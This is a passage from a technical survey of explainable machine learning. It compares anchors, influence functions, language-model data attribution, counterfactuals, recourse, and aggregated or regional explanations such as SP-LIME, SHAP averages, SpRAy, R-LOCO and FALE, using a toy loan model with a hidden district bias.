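The search starts from the empty rule and adds one condition at a time, keeping the most precise candidate. Here it would first choose "no steady job", then add "lives in the district" and stop. With a real model, the algorithm cannot compute precision exactly, so it estimates it from queries that each check whether the prediction stays the same. It keeps sampling the candidate with the best average and its strongest competitor until it can tell them apart with enough confidence. The full version keeps ten candidates at each step, because a greedy search cannot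 undo a bad choice, and returns the qualifying rule with the largest coverage found. Each explanation took between a few seconds and a few minutes. *MAnchors* (2025) speeds up the search by reusing earlier rules.

The threshold can determine whether a bias is visible. At τ = 0.7, "no steady job" qualifies and has twice the coverage, so the applicant's explanation no longer mentions the district. Ties between rules have a similar effect. For a neighbour with a low income and no steady job, "lives in the district, no steady job" and "low income, no steady job" both have precision 1 and coverage 1/4, so the method's criteria do not favour either.

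In a model that predicted whether former prisoners would be arrested again, one anchor for "re-arrested" was being male, black and unmarried, with one to five prior offences and a crime not against property. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that the model would be unfair in bail decisions because race and gender feature prominently in its anchors. But this anchor is only a sufficient condition for the prediction, so it doesn't show what the model would predict for a white man with the same record.

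The researchers also asked 26 students with some training in machine learning to predict models' outputs on new cases, and let them answer "I don't know". On income data, students who had seen one anchor gave a prediction in only 43.1% of cases, but all of those predictions were right. Students who had seen one LIME explanation gave a prediction in 89.2% of cases, and 68.3% of those were right. Multiplying these averages suggests that, in every 100 cases, the LIME group got about 61 right and 28 wrong, while the anchor group got about 43 right and none wrong. Anchors are therefore the better choice when a confident mistake would do more harm than no answer.

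Near a decision boundary, an anchor may need so many conditions that it covers almost nobody else. One prediction of a high salary, which the model made with a probability of only 0.57, needed nine conditions. Ribeiro and colleagues themselves think LIME's scores may be more informative in such cases. Anchors give no score to individual features, so *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats them as a borderline case among attribution methods. Two anchors with opposite predictions can also apply to the same input. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) found such conflicts for every data set and type of model it tested, although Ribeiro and colleagues had considered them unlikely. The conflicts tended to be rarer when the model predicted well.

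### Similar cases, prototypes and ideal inputs

The simplest way to explain a prediction by example is to show a similar case. If the lender shows the refused applicant only a low-income neighbour it also refused, her refusal looks routine. Seeing an approved applicant from outside the district whose other answers match hers would show her that her address mattered.

A prototype is a typical case that represents a group. MMD-critic, a 2016 method by Kim and colleagues, selects prototypes that together resemble a data set and adds some cases that the prototypes represent poorly. Similarity and typicality can both be measured from the data alone, and the examples would then be the same for any model.

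Other examples are synthetic. Besides their saliency maps, Simonyan and colleagues generated images that maximise a network's score for a class, with a penalty to keep pixel values small. Researchers do the same for single units, the small computing elements inside a network. In the loan model, the ideal input is an applicant with a high income and a steady job who lives outside the district, with a score of 7. Such inputs show what the model or unit responds to most strongly, but they don't explain why a particular applicant got her decision.

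### Influence functions

A training example can affect a prediction without resembling the case being explained. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) estimate how a prediction would change if one example were missing from the training data. They adapt influence functions, a technique from statistics, because retraining the model without each example in turn would be too slow.

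Let *L*(*z*, θ) be the loss, or error, on an example *z* when the model's parameters are θ. Training finds the parameters θ̂ that minimise *R*(θ), the average loss over *n* examples. The derivation gives *z* a small extra weight ε and works out how far the minimum moves:

1. At the new minimum, θ̂ + Δ, the gradient is zero: ∇*R*(θ̂ + Δ) + ε∇*L*(*z*, θ̂ + Δ) = 0.
2. The gradient of *R* was also zero at the old minimum. For a small shift, the equation is therefore approximately *H*Δ + ε∇*L*(*z*, θ̂) = 0, where *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how *R* curves.
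3. Solving for the shift gives Δ ≈ −ε*H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*, θ̂).
4. Removing *z* corresponds to ε = −1/*n*, so the loss on a test case *z*ₜ changes by about (1/*n*) ∇*L*(*z*ₜ, θ̂)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, θ̂).

If the result is positive, removing *z* would make the prediction worse, so *z* helped. The simplest way to check the formula is to apply it to a model that predicts the average *m* of *n* numbers, with half the squared error as its loss. Removing the number *y* moves the average by exactly (*m* − *y*)/(*n* − 1), while the formula gives (*m* − *y*)/*n*. With 100 numbers, the estimate is 1% too small.

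The Hessian accounts for how strongly the other examples constrain the parameters, which a similarity measure does not. In one experiment, some of the training images that most helped a network to recognise a fish were pictures of dogs. But the method needs the training data and the model's gradients, so an applicant or regulator who can only query the model cannot use it. It also cannot explain the loan model, which is a formula with no training data.

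Koh and Liang also traced errors on a subgroup to their source. They deleted 20 of the 24 children under ten from the training data for a model of hospital readmission, so that three of the remaining four had been readmitted. The model then misclassified many children. The cause was hard to see from the model's coefficients, since 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the feature that marked a patient as a child. But for the prediction on one misclassified child, the four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential example. One local explanation was enough to find the cause, although the researchers already knew which group to choose the case from.

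The derivation assumes that training has reached the minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction. Deep networks usually violate both assumptions. Koh and Liang still found a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes for a network with about 2,600 parameters. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, found that the accuracy of the estimates depends heavily on the network and its training. For a tiny network, the rank correlation with retraining was 0.97 when training included a penalty on large parameters, but 0.51 without it. Widening another small network from 8 to 50 units cut the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also made the estimates worse. On ImageNet, a very large image collection, even retraining gave noisy results.

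Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argue that most of this mismatch comes from differences between what the formula and retraining measure, rather than from calculation error. The formula starts from the trained parameters, while retraining starts from scratch. Practical versions of the formula also include a term that keeps the parameters near their current values, and developers often stop training before a network reaches a minimum. They show that the formula closely approximates the effect of removing an example while keeping the model's predictions close to what they were. This is good enough for finding mislabelled data, but it does not justify telling an applicant that she would have got the loan if a certain past borrower had repaid.

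### Tracing a language model's output to its training data

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) extended influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters. According to the paper, these models were smaller than the assistant whose answers it studied, and patterns of influence vary with model size.

Later tests have given mixed results. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies from 2025. In one, documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases. In the other, BM25, a standard keyword search, was better than an influence method at finding text that states a fact.

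Sindlinger and colleagues ran a more controlled test on small models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They trained each model with and without the sentences containing a certain grammatical pattern or fact, and kept the test items that only the model trained on those sentences got right. Influence functions should rank those sentences highly for these items. With the best method, the sentences made up as much as 86% of the top ten for one pattern ("There are few cars"), but only 30% for reflexives such as "himself" and at most 35% for facts. Many of the other top sentences were still relevant. For facts learned from Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten mentioned just one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France.

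*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial explanation for the failures. The researchers fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew which documents it had learned each answer from. One method, TRAK, found about 90% of the supporting documents when each fact appeared in a single document, but less than 10% when it appeared in 50. Keyword search did well throughout, partly because the invented facts contained distinctive words.

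The researchers found that the standard loss hides the evidence. If *p* is the probability that the model gives to the correct token, then

∇(−log *p*) = (1 − *p*) · ∇(−log[*p*/(1 − *p*)]).

The factor 1 − *p* shrinks the gradient to almost zero for any token that the model predicts confidently, including tokens that state the fact it has learned. Averaging over a whole document weakens the signal further. When Yu and colleagues dropped the 1 − *p* factor and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document, the share of supporting documents found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. On an existing benchmark, they deleted the top-ranked documents and retrained the model. Making both changes to the strongest method increased the resulting accuracy drop from 30% to 46%, so the improvement is not limited to invented facts.

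These methods are useful for shortlisting training documents, but they are weak evidence that a particular document caused an answer. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched the effects of removing or reweighting data. Different methods can also give different results, so someone could choose the one that supports a claim they already want to make, a risk *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) acknowledges. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) proposes judging the methods by whether they improve decisions about training data.

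### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of an input that would have received a different decision. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a person who was denied a loan with an income of £30,000 but would have got it with £45,000. They wanted such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or obtain a better one later, without requiring companies to disclose how their models work.

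To find a counterfactual *x*′ for an input *x*, they choose a target output *y*′ and solve

min over *x*′, max over λ:  λ·(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′).

The first term penalises missing the target and the second penalises moving far from the original input. In practice, the algorithm raises λ until the output is close enough to the target. It starts from several random points because the search can get stuck, and the different end points can serve as alternative explanations. The suggested distance is

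*d*(*x*, *x*′) = Σₖ |*x*ₖ − *x*′ₖ| / MADₖ,

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of feature *k* from its own median. Dividing by it makes a change cheaper in a feature that varies widely between people. Using absolute rather than squared differences favours sparse counterfactuals, which change only a few features. The formula needs a repair for yes/no features on which most people give the same answer, because their MAD is zero.

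The choice of distance strongly affected the counterfactuals that Wachter and colleagues generated for a network that predicted law students' grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. With plain squared distance, the counterfactuals gave race meaningless values such as 0.3, and forcing race to be 0 or 1 produced impossible grade averages such as −1.6. With the MAD distance, the counterfactuals changed the exam score and left the earlier grades alone. They also changed race to white for both black students in the example, but did not change it for the three white students. This showed that the model depended on race, although Wachter and colleagues note that this does not by itself prove illegal discrimination.

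A counterfactual that leaves out a feature is much weaker evidence that the model ignores it. The refused applicant could get the loan with either a steady job, for a score of 3, or a move out of the district, for a score of 5. But if the lender sets the target output at 3, the lowest score that it approves, the formula penalises the move for overshooting and returns only the steady job, so the explanation doesn't mention the district. If the target is "approve" instead, the formula ranks the two changes equally.

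A change that reverses the decision may still be useless as advice, so researchers add further requirements. The change should be feasible for the person, which rules out becoming younger, and plausible, meaning that people with the resulting combination of features could exist. It should also be causally consistent, meaning that it accounts for what else would change as a result. If moving out of the district meant losing her high income, the applicant would still score 1 and the lender would still refuse her. A steady job would get her the loan even if it paid less.

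Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out causal models. They argue that accurate ones are hard to build and explain, and that a person checking her file for errors doesn't need one, because a mistake in one entry need not affect the others. This is a good reason to leave them out when someone is contesting a decision, but a poor one when she is working out what to change in her life to get a different decision.

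### Recourse

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, study recourse, a person's ability to turn an unfavourable decision into a favourable one by changing features within her control. A linear classifier approves a person with features *x* if a weighted sum *w*·*x* is at least zero. For someone it refuses, they look for the action *a* that solves

minimise cost(*a*; *x*)  subject to  *w*·(*x* + *a*) ≥ 0 and *a* ∈ *A*(*x*).

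*A*(*x*) is the set of actions available to that person. It excludes changes to fixed features such as age, and allows some features to change in only one direction, since people can gain a doctorate but not lose it. Ustun and colleagues express the search for an action as an integer program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software can solve to find the easiest action or prove that none exists. The software solved each case in less than a tenth of a second.

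The proof matters because an ordinary search can fail even when a solution exists. Ustun and colleagues raise this objection to Wachter's method and add that it may recommend changing a fixed feature. They also claim that it considers only changes seen in the training data, but the published algorithm searches over synthetic inputs.

The loan model's score is not linear, but its decisions match a linear rule that approves an applicant if 2·*H* + *I* − *P* ≥ 1. If applicants can change their income and job history but not their address, everyone the lender refuses has recourse through a steady job. But even a fully transparent model can leave someone without recourse. Suppose a disability prevents the applicant with a high income from holding a steady job. Her sum then stays at 0, which proves that she has no recourse. A person outside the district with the same disability and a low income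 could still get the loan by earning more.

Routine modelling choices can remove recourse. Ustun and colleagues trained several versions of a credit model on data from 30,000 people, with penalties of different strengths on the number of features used. The test error barely changed, but stronger penalties left some people without recourse. Among those who still had it, the median person had to shift some feature by at least 39 percentiles, up from 20. The lack of recourse came from a feature recording whether someone had ever defaulted. Replacing it with a feature for recent defaults would let people recover from a bad record.

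The same software can list alternative actions, and Ustun and colleagues suggest including such a list in US lenders' refusal notices. Some of the advice would be foolish to follow. One list, for a 28-year-old, included going from zero to one payment that was 60 to 89 days late, which may well raise the model's score. Advice can also fail if the applicant unknowingly changes another feature that the list does not mention. For nonlinear models, the researchers suggest applying the method to a local linear approximation, which may find a useful action but cannot prove that none exists.

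### One refusal in three forms

| Form | Explanation for the refused applicant | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor | The lender refuses everyone in the district without a steady job. | Predicting decisions about other people |
| Similar case | A person outside the district with the same income and no steady job got the loan. | Challenging the lender to justify the difference |
| Counterfactual | She would get the loan with a steady job or an address outside the district. | Changing or contesting the decision |

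The anchor shows that income makes no difference for people in the district without a steady job, which neither of the other explanations establishes. But it does not identify a remedy, because it covers both this applicant, who would benefit from leaving the district, and her low-income neighbour, who would not. The counterfactual gives the applicant a remedy but does not show who else could use it. The similar case is a precedent, a decision the lender has made and may have to defend. An influential training example would instead give the developer a record to check or correct.

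Only the anchor comes with a measure of how many people it describes. Its coverage of 1/4 amounts to half of the applicants in the district. The anchor still cannot establish subgroup bias, because it gives no information about applicants outside the district who lack steady jobs, half of whom the lender approves.

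## Global and regional pictures built from many local explanations

An explanation of one refusal covers one applicant, or at most similar applicants. To describe how a model treats a whole group, an auditor can explain many predictions and combine the results. The auditor can pick a few representative explanations, average the scores, average curves of the model's output, or sort the explanations into clusters. Each of these methods discards detail, which can hide how the model treats a subgroup.

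### Picking representative explanations

Nobody will read thousands of explanations, so Ribeiro and colleagues added a selection step to LIME, called SP-LIME. It chooses *B* cases for a user to inspect, where *B* is the number she has time for:

1. Explain every case with LIME and arrange the results in a matrix *W*, with a row for each case and a column for each feature. The entry *W*ᵢⱼ is the size of feature *j*'s weight in the explanation of case *i*, ignoring its sign.
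2. Give each feature a global importance *I*ⱼ = √(Σᵢ *W*ᵢⱼ), so that features with weight in many explanations count for more.
3. Measure the coverage of a set of cases *V* by adding up the importance of every feature that appears in at least one of their explanations: *c*(*V*) = Σⱼ *I*ⱼ, over all *j* with *W*ᵢⱼ > 0 for some *i* in *V*.
4. Starting from an empty set, keep adding the case that raises coverage the most, until there are *B* cases.

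If two documents have the same explanation, the second adds nothing once the first is in the set, so the algorithm picks a document whose explanation has different words. Finding the best set is NP-hard, but coverage has diminishing returns, meaning that a case never adds more to a large set than to a smaller set within it. This property (submodularity, the "S" in SP-LIME) guarantees that the greedy algorithm reaches at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best coverage.

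Ribeiro and colleagues tested SP-LIME's selection on people recruited online, who chose between two classifiers. One was the newsgroup classifier that relied on words from message headers. It scored 94% on posts but only 57.3% on pages from a new collection of websites. The other was trained on posts with many of the words that do not generalise removed, and scored 88.6% on posts and 69.0% on the websites. Choosing by accuracy on posts would therefore have favoured the classifier that did worse on the websites. Participants who saw explanations of six documents mostly picked the better classifier, and SP-LIME's selection helped them more than a random selection did. In a second experiment, participants marked words for deletion over three rounds. They removed an average of 200 words with SP-LIME and 157 with random selection, and the SP-LIME classifiers did better on the websites.

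However, coverage depends only on whether a feature appears in an explanation, not on whether its weight differs between cases. With the LIME settings used earlier for the refused applicant, all three features of the loan model have nonzero weights in every applicant's explanation. One explanation therefore reaches full coverage, and adding another from the other side of the district boundary would not increase it, even though income has a weight of 3 outside the district and 1 inside. SP-LIME is better at exposing a word that should not matter for anyone than a feature whose effect varies from person to person.

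### Averaging Shapley values

The usual way to turn Shapley values into a global ranking is to average their absolute sizes over *n* cases:

importance of feature *j* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |φⱼ(*x*ᵢ)|.

Without the absolute value, positive and negative scores would cancel out. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, made computing many local explanations practical for models that combine many decision trees, which are popular for tabular data. Their algorithm, TreeExplainer, uses the structure of the trees to compute exact Shapley values in polynomial time. On their kidney disease data, a method that treats the model as a black box would have needed almost two days of processor time to estimate these values.

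Lundberg and colleagues applied TreeExplainer to a model that predicted the risk of death over twenty years from 79 features, using US health survey records of 14,407 people. A bar chart of the average size of each feature's effect made several medical measurements look unimportant. Plotting a dot for each person showed that these measurements barely affected most people's predicted risk but raised it sharply for a few. The average hides this because it combines how strong an effect is with how common it is. A feature that adds 2 points to the risk of one person in a hundred has the same average as one that adds 0.02 points to everyone's.

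Plotting people individually also showed that the same blood pressure, 180 mmHg, raised the predicted risk by different amounts, with a larger increase when high blood pressure began early in life. Lundberg and colleagues separated such effects by splitting each Shapley value into a main effect and interactions with other features. The predicted risk was always higher for men than for women, but the interaction between age and sex showed that the gap was largest at about age 60. In the loan model, the refused applicant's +0.5 for income splits into a main effect of +1 and an interaction of −0.5 with her district, whose role is not visible in the +0.5 alone.

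The same approach can explain a model's errors instead of its predictions. Lundberg and colleagues studied a model that predicted how long hospital procedures would take, and swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through the hospital's records. The swap was not visible in the model's overall error, but the part of the error that Shapley values assigned to one of the rooms jumped when the swap began. Plots of these values also revealed a real fault in the hospital's electronic records that nobody had noticed.

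### Averaging curves

Another approach is to vary one feature and follow the output. Take one applicant, change her income in steps while keeping her other answers fixed, and plot the model's output at each step. The result is an individual curve, which statisticians call an individual conditional expectation. The average of everyone's curves is the partial dependence of the model on that feature:

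PDⱼ(*v*) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *f*(*x*ᵢ with feature *j* set to *v*).

When features are related, this average includes impossible cases. To draw the curve for the number of rooms in a house-price model, for example, the calculation would put ten rooms into a flat of 30 square metres. Accumulated local effects avoid most of this by moving each case only a short way. Giannopoulos, Sacharidis and colleagues (2023), in *FALE*, describe how to estimate them:

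1. Divide the feature's range into bins.
2. For each case in a bin, set the feature to the bin's upper edge and then to its lower edge, and take the difference between the two outputs.
3. Average the differences within each bin.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest bin to the value of interest, and shift the finished curve so that its mean is zero.

Accumulated local effects address the problem of unrealistic inputs, but they still average over everyone in a bin. If a feature raises the output for half of those people and lowers it equally for the other half, the curve is flat across that bin.

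### How averages hide the district

Every measure in the following table comes from the loan model's exact formula, so the differences between rows are not due to sampling or estimation. An "effect" here is the change in score when a feature switches from no to yes.

| Measure | Applicants | Income | Job history | District |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute Shapley value | all | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
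| | outside the district | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| | inside the district | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average effect on the score | all | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| | outside the district | +4 | +2 | −2 |
| | inside the district | 0 | +2 | −2 |

A high income adds 4 points for applicants outside the district and nothing for those inside, whereas a steady job adds 2 points for everyone. This difference doesn't appear in the rows for all applicants, which suggest that the model relies on three features equally and that a high income is worth 2 points, as much as a steady job.

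The local explanations still contain the difference. The individual curves for income form two sets, one rising and one flat. Job history has a Shapley value of either +1 or −1, but income has four values, +1.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, so income's contribution must depend on something else. An auditor who suspects that the district matters can split the average by district and find the cause. Without that suspicion, the auditor must search for the right split, and with thirty features there are 435 pairs to consider.

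The split does not solve the problem for the Shapley values, which still give income an average of 0.5 inside the district.

### Clustering explanations

An auditor can use clustering to look for groups without naming them first. Lundberg and colleagues clustered the people in the mortality data by their Shapley values rather than their medical measurements, which grouped together people who had similar risks for similar reasons. Shapley values are all in the units of the model's output, so the researchers did not have to decide how many kilograms of weight should count as much as a year of age.

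K-means, a standard algorithm that groups points around cluster averages, can divide the loan model's applicants into two clusters by their Shapley values. The best division puts high earners outside the district in one cluster and everyone else in the other. High earners inside the district are grouped with low earners because the model treats them alike.

*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which clusters the heat maps from a whole collection of images to look for spurious signals in image classifiers. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated cues. The paper's best-known case is a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph. A single heat map can show the tag only if the auditor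 happens to choose a photograph that has one.

It starts from heat maps made by layer-wise relevance propagation. This technique starts with the network's output and works backwards, dividing each unit's relevance *R* among the units that feed into it:

*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*z*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *z*ₖⱼ) · *R*ⱼ,

where *z*ᵢⱼ is the contribution of unit *i* to unit *j* in the next layer. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the scores of the pixels add up to the output. SpRAy then proceeds as Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe:

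1. Compute a heat map *h*ᵢ for every image, and usually shrink it to save time and reduce noise.
2. Link each heat map to its nearest neighbours, with a similarity such as *s*ᵢⱼ = exp(−‖*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ‖² / 2σ²). All other similarities are zero.
3. Put the similarities in a matrix *S* and each heat map's total similarity in a diagonal matrix *D*. The eigenvectors of 1 − *D*⁻¹*S* with the smallest eigenvalues, where 1 is the identity matrix, give each heat map a short list of coordinates. Heat maps with strong links get similar coordinates.
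4. Cluster the coordinates and inspect the images in each cluster.

In step 4, a person still has to recognise that the horses in a cluster share a tag. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) made this easier for large collections by plotting the coordinates in two dimensions. The preprint of *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) also reports a test on recordings of two Atari games, in which clustering the heat maps separated important phases of play more clearly than clustering the game frames.

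### A harder test of SpRAy

Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy on rarer and less obvious shortcuts. They trained classifiers on small image datasets in which an irrelevant feature nearly determined the class, such as the brightness of the background, the opacity of a watermark, or a person's gender in a task about hair colour. In most datasets, at least one class of 500 images had only ten that broke the pattern. One classifier scored 97.5% on validation images with the same shortcut, but only 51.1% on a balanced test set and 1.8% on the worst group of images.

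SpRAy had to sort the images by whether the shortcut was present. Its labels were good enough for five of the nine collections, but nearly perfect only when the shortcut was background brightness. In one collection with watermarks, only six of the 30 images SpRAy assigned to a minority group belonged there. It found no usable groups for gender, and the plots often grouped those images by background colour instead. In a collection of tissue images, SpRAy picked out a black bar that covered part of some pictures.

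The labels also took a lot of manual work. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups, so Delzer and Bender tried many settings and drew the clusters by hand on two-dimensional plots. They doubt that someone unaware of the shortcut could have reproduced their results. Gender resembles a subgroup bias more than the other shortcuts in the study do, so the method's failure on gender matters more to an auditor than its success on brightness. However, the tiny minority groups made the test unusually hard, and the horse classifier's tag was easier to detect because it was either present or absent.

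The study also compared five ways of repairing the classifiers. Counterfactual knowledge distillation, which Bender helped develop, gave the best average accuracy across groups on six of the nine collections. On one of the brightness collections, it raised that accuracy from 51.1% to 94.5%. The method generates counterfactual images and asks a judge whether the true class has changed along with the classifier's decision. If only the shortcut has changed, the method adds the image to the training data with its original label.

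This repair needs no group labels, but it needs a reliable judge, for which Delzer and Bender used a second model trained on balanced data. The other four methods need group labels and mostly did worse with SpRAy's labels than with the true ones. One of them, which penalises sensitivity to the shortcut, reached 79.8% on images of ovarian follicles when given the true labels but 68.8% when given SpRAy's, below the uncorrected classifier's 72.5%.

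### Regional explanations

Averaging local explanations is harmless if the model treats everyone in the average the same way. Regional explanations try to find parts of the input space where this is true and describe each one separately. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) argues that this can also be more accurate than explaining each case on its own, because a case's Shapley values also depend on how the model behaves elsewhere.

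Their theorem concerns models that use a different linear formula in each of several box-shaped regions, with features that vary independently. It shows that a feature's Shapley value is a sum of terms from all the regions, including those that the case does not belong to. Suppose that

*f*(*X*) = *a*₁*X*₁ + *a*₂*X*₂ if *X*₆ ≤ 0, and *a*₃*X*₃ + *a*₄*X*₄ if *X*₆ > 0.

For a case with *X*₆ ≤ 0, the model does not use *X*₃, yet the Shapley value of *X*₃ is

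φ₃ = *K* · *a*₃ · (*x*₃ − E[*X*₃]),

where E[*X*₃] is the average of *X*₃ and *K* is proportional to the probability that *X*₆ > 0. The loan model has the same structure, with the district as the switch. For the refused applicant, *a* is 4, her income is ½ above average and *K* is ¼ (half of the orders times half of the applicants), which gives the same 0.5 as the earlier SHAP calculation.

Amoukou and Brunel write that Shapley values can credit features that are irrelevant both locally and globally. In their theorem, however, "globally" irrelevant only means that a feature plays no part in defining the regions. When features are independent, a feature that the model never uses still gets a Shapley value of zero. The 0.5 misleads an auditor only if they take it as evidence that the model rewards income inside the district.

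LIME had the same problem in an experiment, where it gave nonzero weights to features that the model did not use for the cases in question. In a separate test on German credit data, halving LIME's kernel width reversed the sign of 20% of its coefficients.

Their alternative is R-LOCO (Regional Leave Out COvariates):

1. Fit one model to the predictions using all the features, and another without each feature in turn.
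2. For each case, record how much worse the prediction gets without feature *j*. Call this Δⱼ.
3. Cluster the cases by their lists of Δ values, so that cases that depend on the same features end up together.
4. Average Δⱼ within each cluster and use the averages to explain every member. Assign a new case to a cluster by the distance between its inputs and those of the members.

With squared error and exact calculation, Δ for income in the loan model is 4 for everyone outside the district and 0 for everyone inside. R-LOCO therefore gives income a score of zero inside the district, while SHAP does not. Amoukou and Brunel prove that if a cluster lies entirely within one of the model's regions, its scores do not depend on the formulas in other regions. If the cluster includes cases from other regions, the error grows in proportion to their share.

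R-LOCO was tested on three artificial models whose important features were known. The table shows the share of truly important features that each method ranked at the top, excluding the features that define the regions.

| Method | Linear formulas | Curved formulas | Interacting features |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 97% | 86% | 67% |
| R-LOCO given the true regions | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| R-LOCO, clustering the inputs instead | 89% | 74% | 65% |
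| One global ranking (LOCO) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| SHAP | 41% | 30% | 44% |
| LIME | 53% | 43% | 44% |

SHAP's 41% is hard to reconcile with the theorem. In the linear test, exact Shapley values multiply a feature the model uses by ¾ and an unused one by ¼, so a used feature should rank in the top two about 80% of the time. That still leaves a real error rate of about 20%, but the table probably exaggerates SHAP's disadvantage.

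The two real data sets had no known answer, so Amoukou and Brunel set the top-ranked features to zero and measured how much the model's error changed. R-LOCO did best on the diabetes data. On the Californian housing data, it was best at finding the three most important features, but an earlier regional method was slightly better for the rest. These results are weaker evidence than those from the artificial models, because setting features to zero creates inputs unlike those the model was trained on.

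R-LOCO can also miss bias in an audit, because it measures how much worse the model predicts when refitted without a feature, and other features may compensate. If a lender's model penalises applicants from a district that is easy to infer from the rest of the form, the model refitted without the district will predict almost as well, and R-LOCO will rate the district as unimportant.

### Are the regions describable and stable?

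A cluster is only a list of cases. To report a bias, an auditor needs a description of its members, such as "applicants who live in the district", and needs to know that another run would find the same group.

Amoukou and Brunel checked the first point by training a decision tree to predict which cluster each case belonged to. For the linear model, the tree split first on *X*₆, the feature that actually separates the regions, but then also on *X*₄, which does not. When they clustered the inputs instead of the Δ values, the tree split first on *X*₅, which the model does not use. They also tried forming the regions with a tree-based algorithm, which should make the regions easier to describe. Its accuracy was lower, at 90%, 73% and 50% on the three models.

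In a stability test that varied the number of clusters from 2 to 20, accuracy stayed between 96% and 98% on the linear model and between 83% and 96% on the curved one. This is reassuring for someone who wants an explanation of one case, because splitting a uniform region into several pieces does little harm. But an auditor with 20 clusters would have to describe 20 groups instead of 2, and accuracy does not show whether the same people are grouped together from one run to the next.

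In the loan model, clustering can fail to reveal the subgroup. If an algorithm must form two clusters from the Δ values, splitting by district and splitting by income fit equally well, because income matters only outside the district and the district matters only for high earners. With the income split, the average Δ for income is 2 in both clusters, so the subgroup is hidden again. Using four clusters removes the tie, because each combination of income and district gets its own region. An auditor who tried only two clusters could get either split, depending on where the algorithm started.

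R-LOCO can also miss a difference between groups completely. Suppose a model adds *X*₂ to the output for one group and subtracts it for another. Leaving out *X*₂ worsens the predictions equally in both groups, so their Δ values are identical and no clustering algorithm can separate them. Amoukou and Brunel, who credit reviewers with this counterexample, suggest adding the signed change in the prediction, which distinguishes the two groups. This addition is important in a bias audit, which is meant to find features that help one group and harm another.

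R-LOCO also has a weakness in how it assigns new cases to clusters. The published rule sums a case's distances to all the members of each cluster instead of averaging them, so it can assign a case to a small cluster even when the case is much closer to a large one. This matters in an audit because the clusters that need the most care are often small.

### Plotting unfairness across a feature

Regions are easy to describe if the auditor defines them by the values of a feature, as FALE (Fairness-aware Accumulated Local Effects) does. It computes accumulated local effects but replaces the model's output with a measure of unfairness between two groups, such as the absolute difference between the shares of each group that get the favourable outcome. For each bin of a feature such as age, FALE moves everyone in the bin to its upper edge and then to its lower edge, measures the unfairness both times,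 and accumulates the differences across bins. The plot also shows how many members of each group fall into each bin, so a user can discount a large gap among very few people.

Giannopoulos and colleagues demonstrated FALE on a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. Over the whole test set, the share of men predicted to earn more than that was 0.177 higher than the share of women. The FALE plot for age showed that this gap was much larger among middle-aged people and slightly smaller among the young. They describe FALE as a first step for finding where an auditor should look, and they did not test whether it helps people find biases.

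In the loan model, the overall gap in approval rates between applicants outside and inside the district is 0.25. In the FALE plot for income, the gap is 0 for low earners and 0.5 for high earners. In the plot for job history, it is 0 for people with a steady job and 0.5 for those without one. Together, the plots suggest that the gap is largest among high earners without a steady job, but neither shows that the lender approves all of these applicants outside the district and none inside it, a gap of 1. Giannopoulos and colleagues plan a version of FALE that plots two features at once.

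Because the unfairness measure takes an absolute value, it can hide which gender is disadvantaged. Giannopoulos and colleagues motivate their work with a promotion system that looks fair by gender and by race separately but disadvantages white women and non-white men. If the system responds directly to race and gender, and the gender gap is equally large among white and non-white people, the measure gives the same unfairness for both races and FALE draws a flat line. A signed difference would show that the gap reverses. The user would still have to decide in advance which two groups to compare, and a plot of gaps between men and women cannot show a bias against a district.

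## Distilling a model into a simpler one

An auditor can also skip the individual explanations and train one readable model to imitate the black box. Researchers call this distillation, and they first used it to transfer what a large model had learned to a smaller, faster one. As a way of explaining a model, it takes three steps:

1. Run the black box on a set of inputs and record its outputs. The inputs need no true outcomes.
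2. Train a readable model, such as a small decision tree, treating those outputs as the correct answers.
3. Measure fidelity on inputs that the training did not use.

Distilling a model into a simpler one produces a global surrogate, whereas LIME fits a separate local surrogate around each input. *ReasonX* (2026) trains a three-level tree on a neural network's decisions in a few lines of code, and users can then query the tree with logical constraints.

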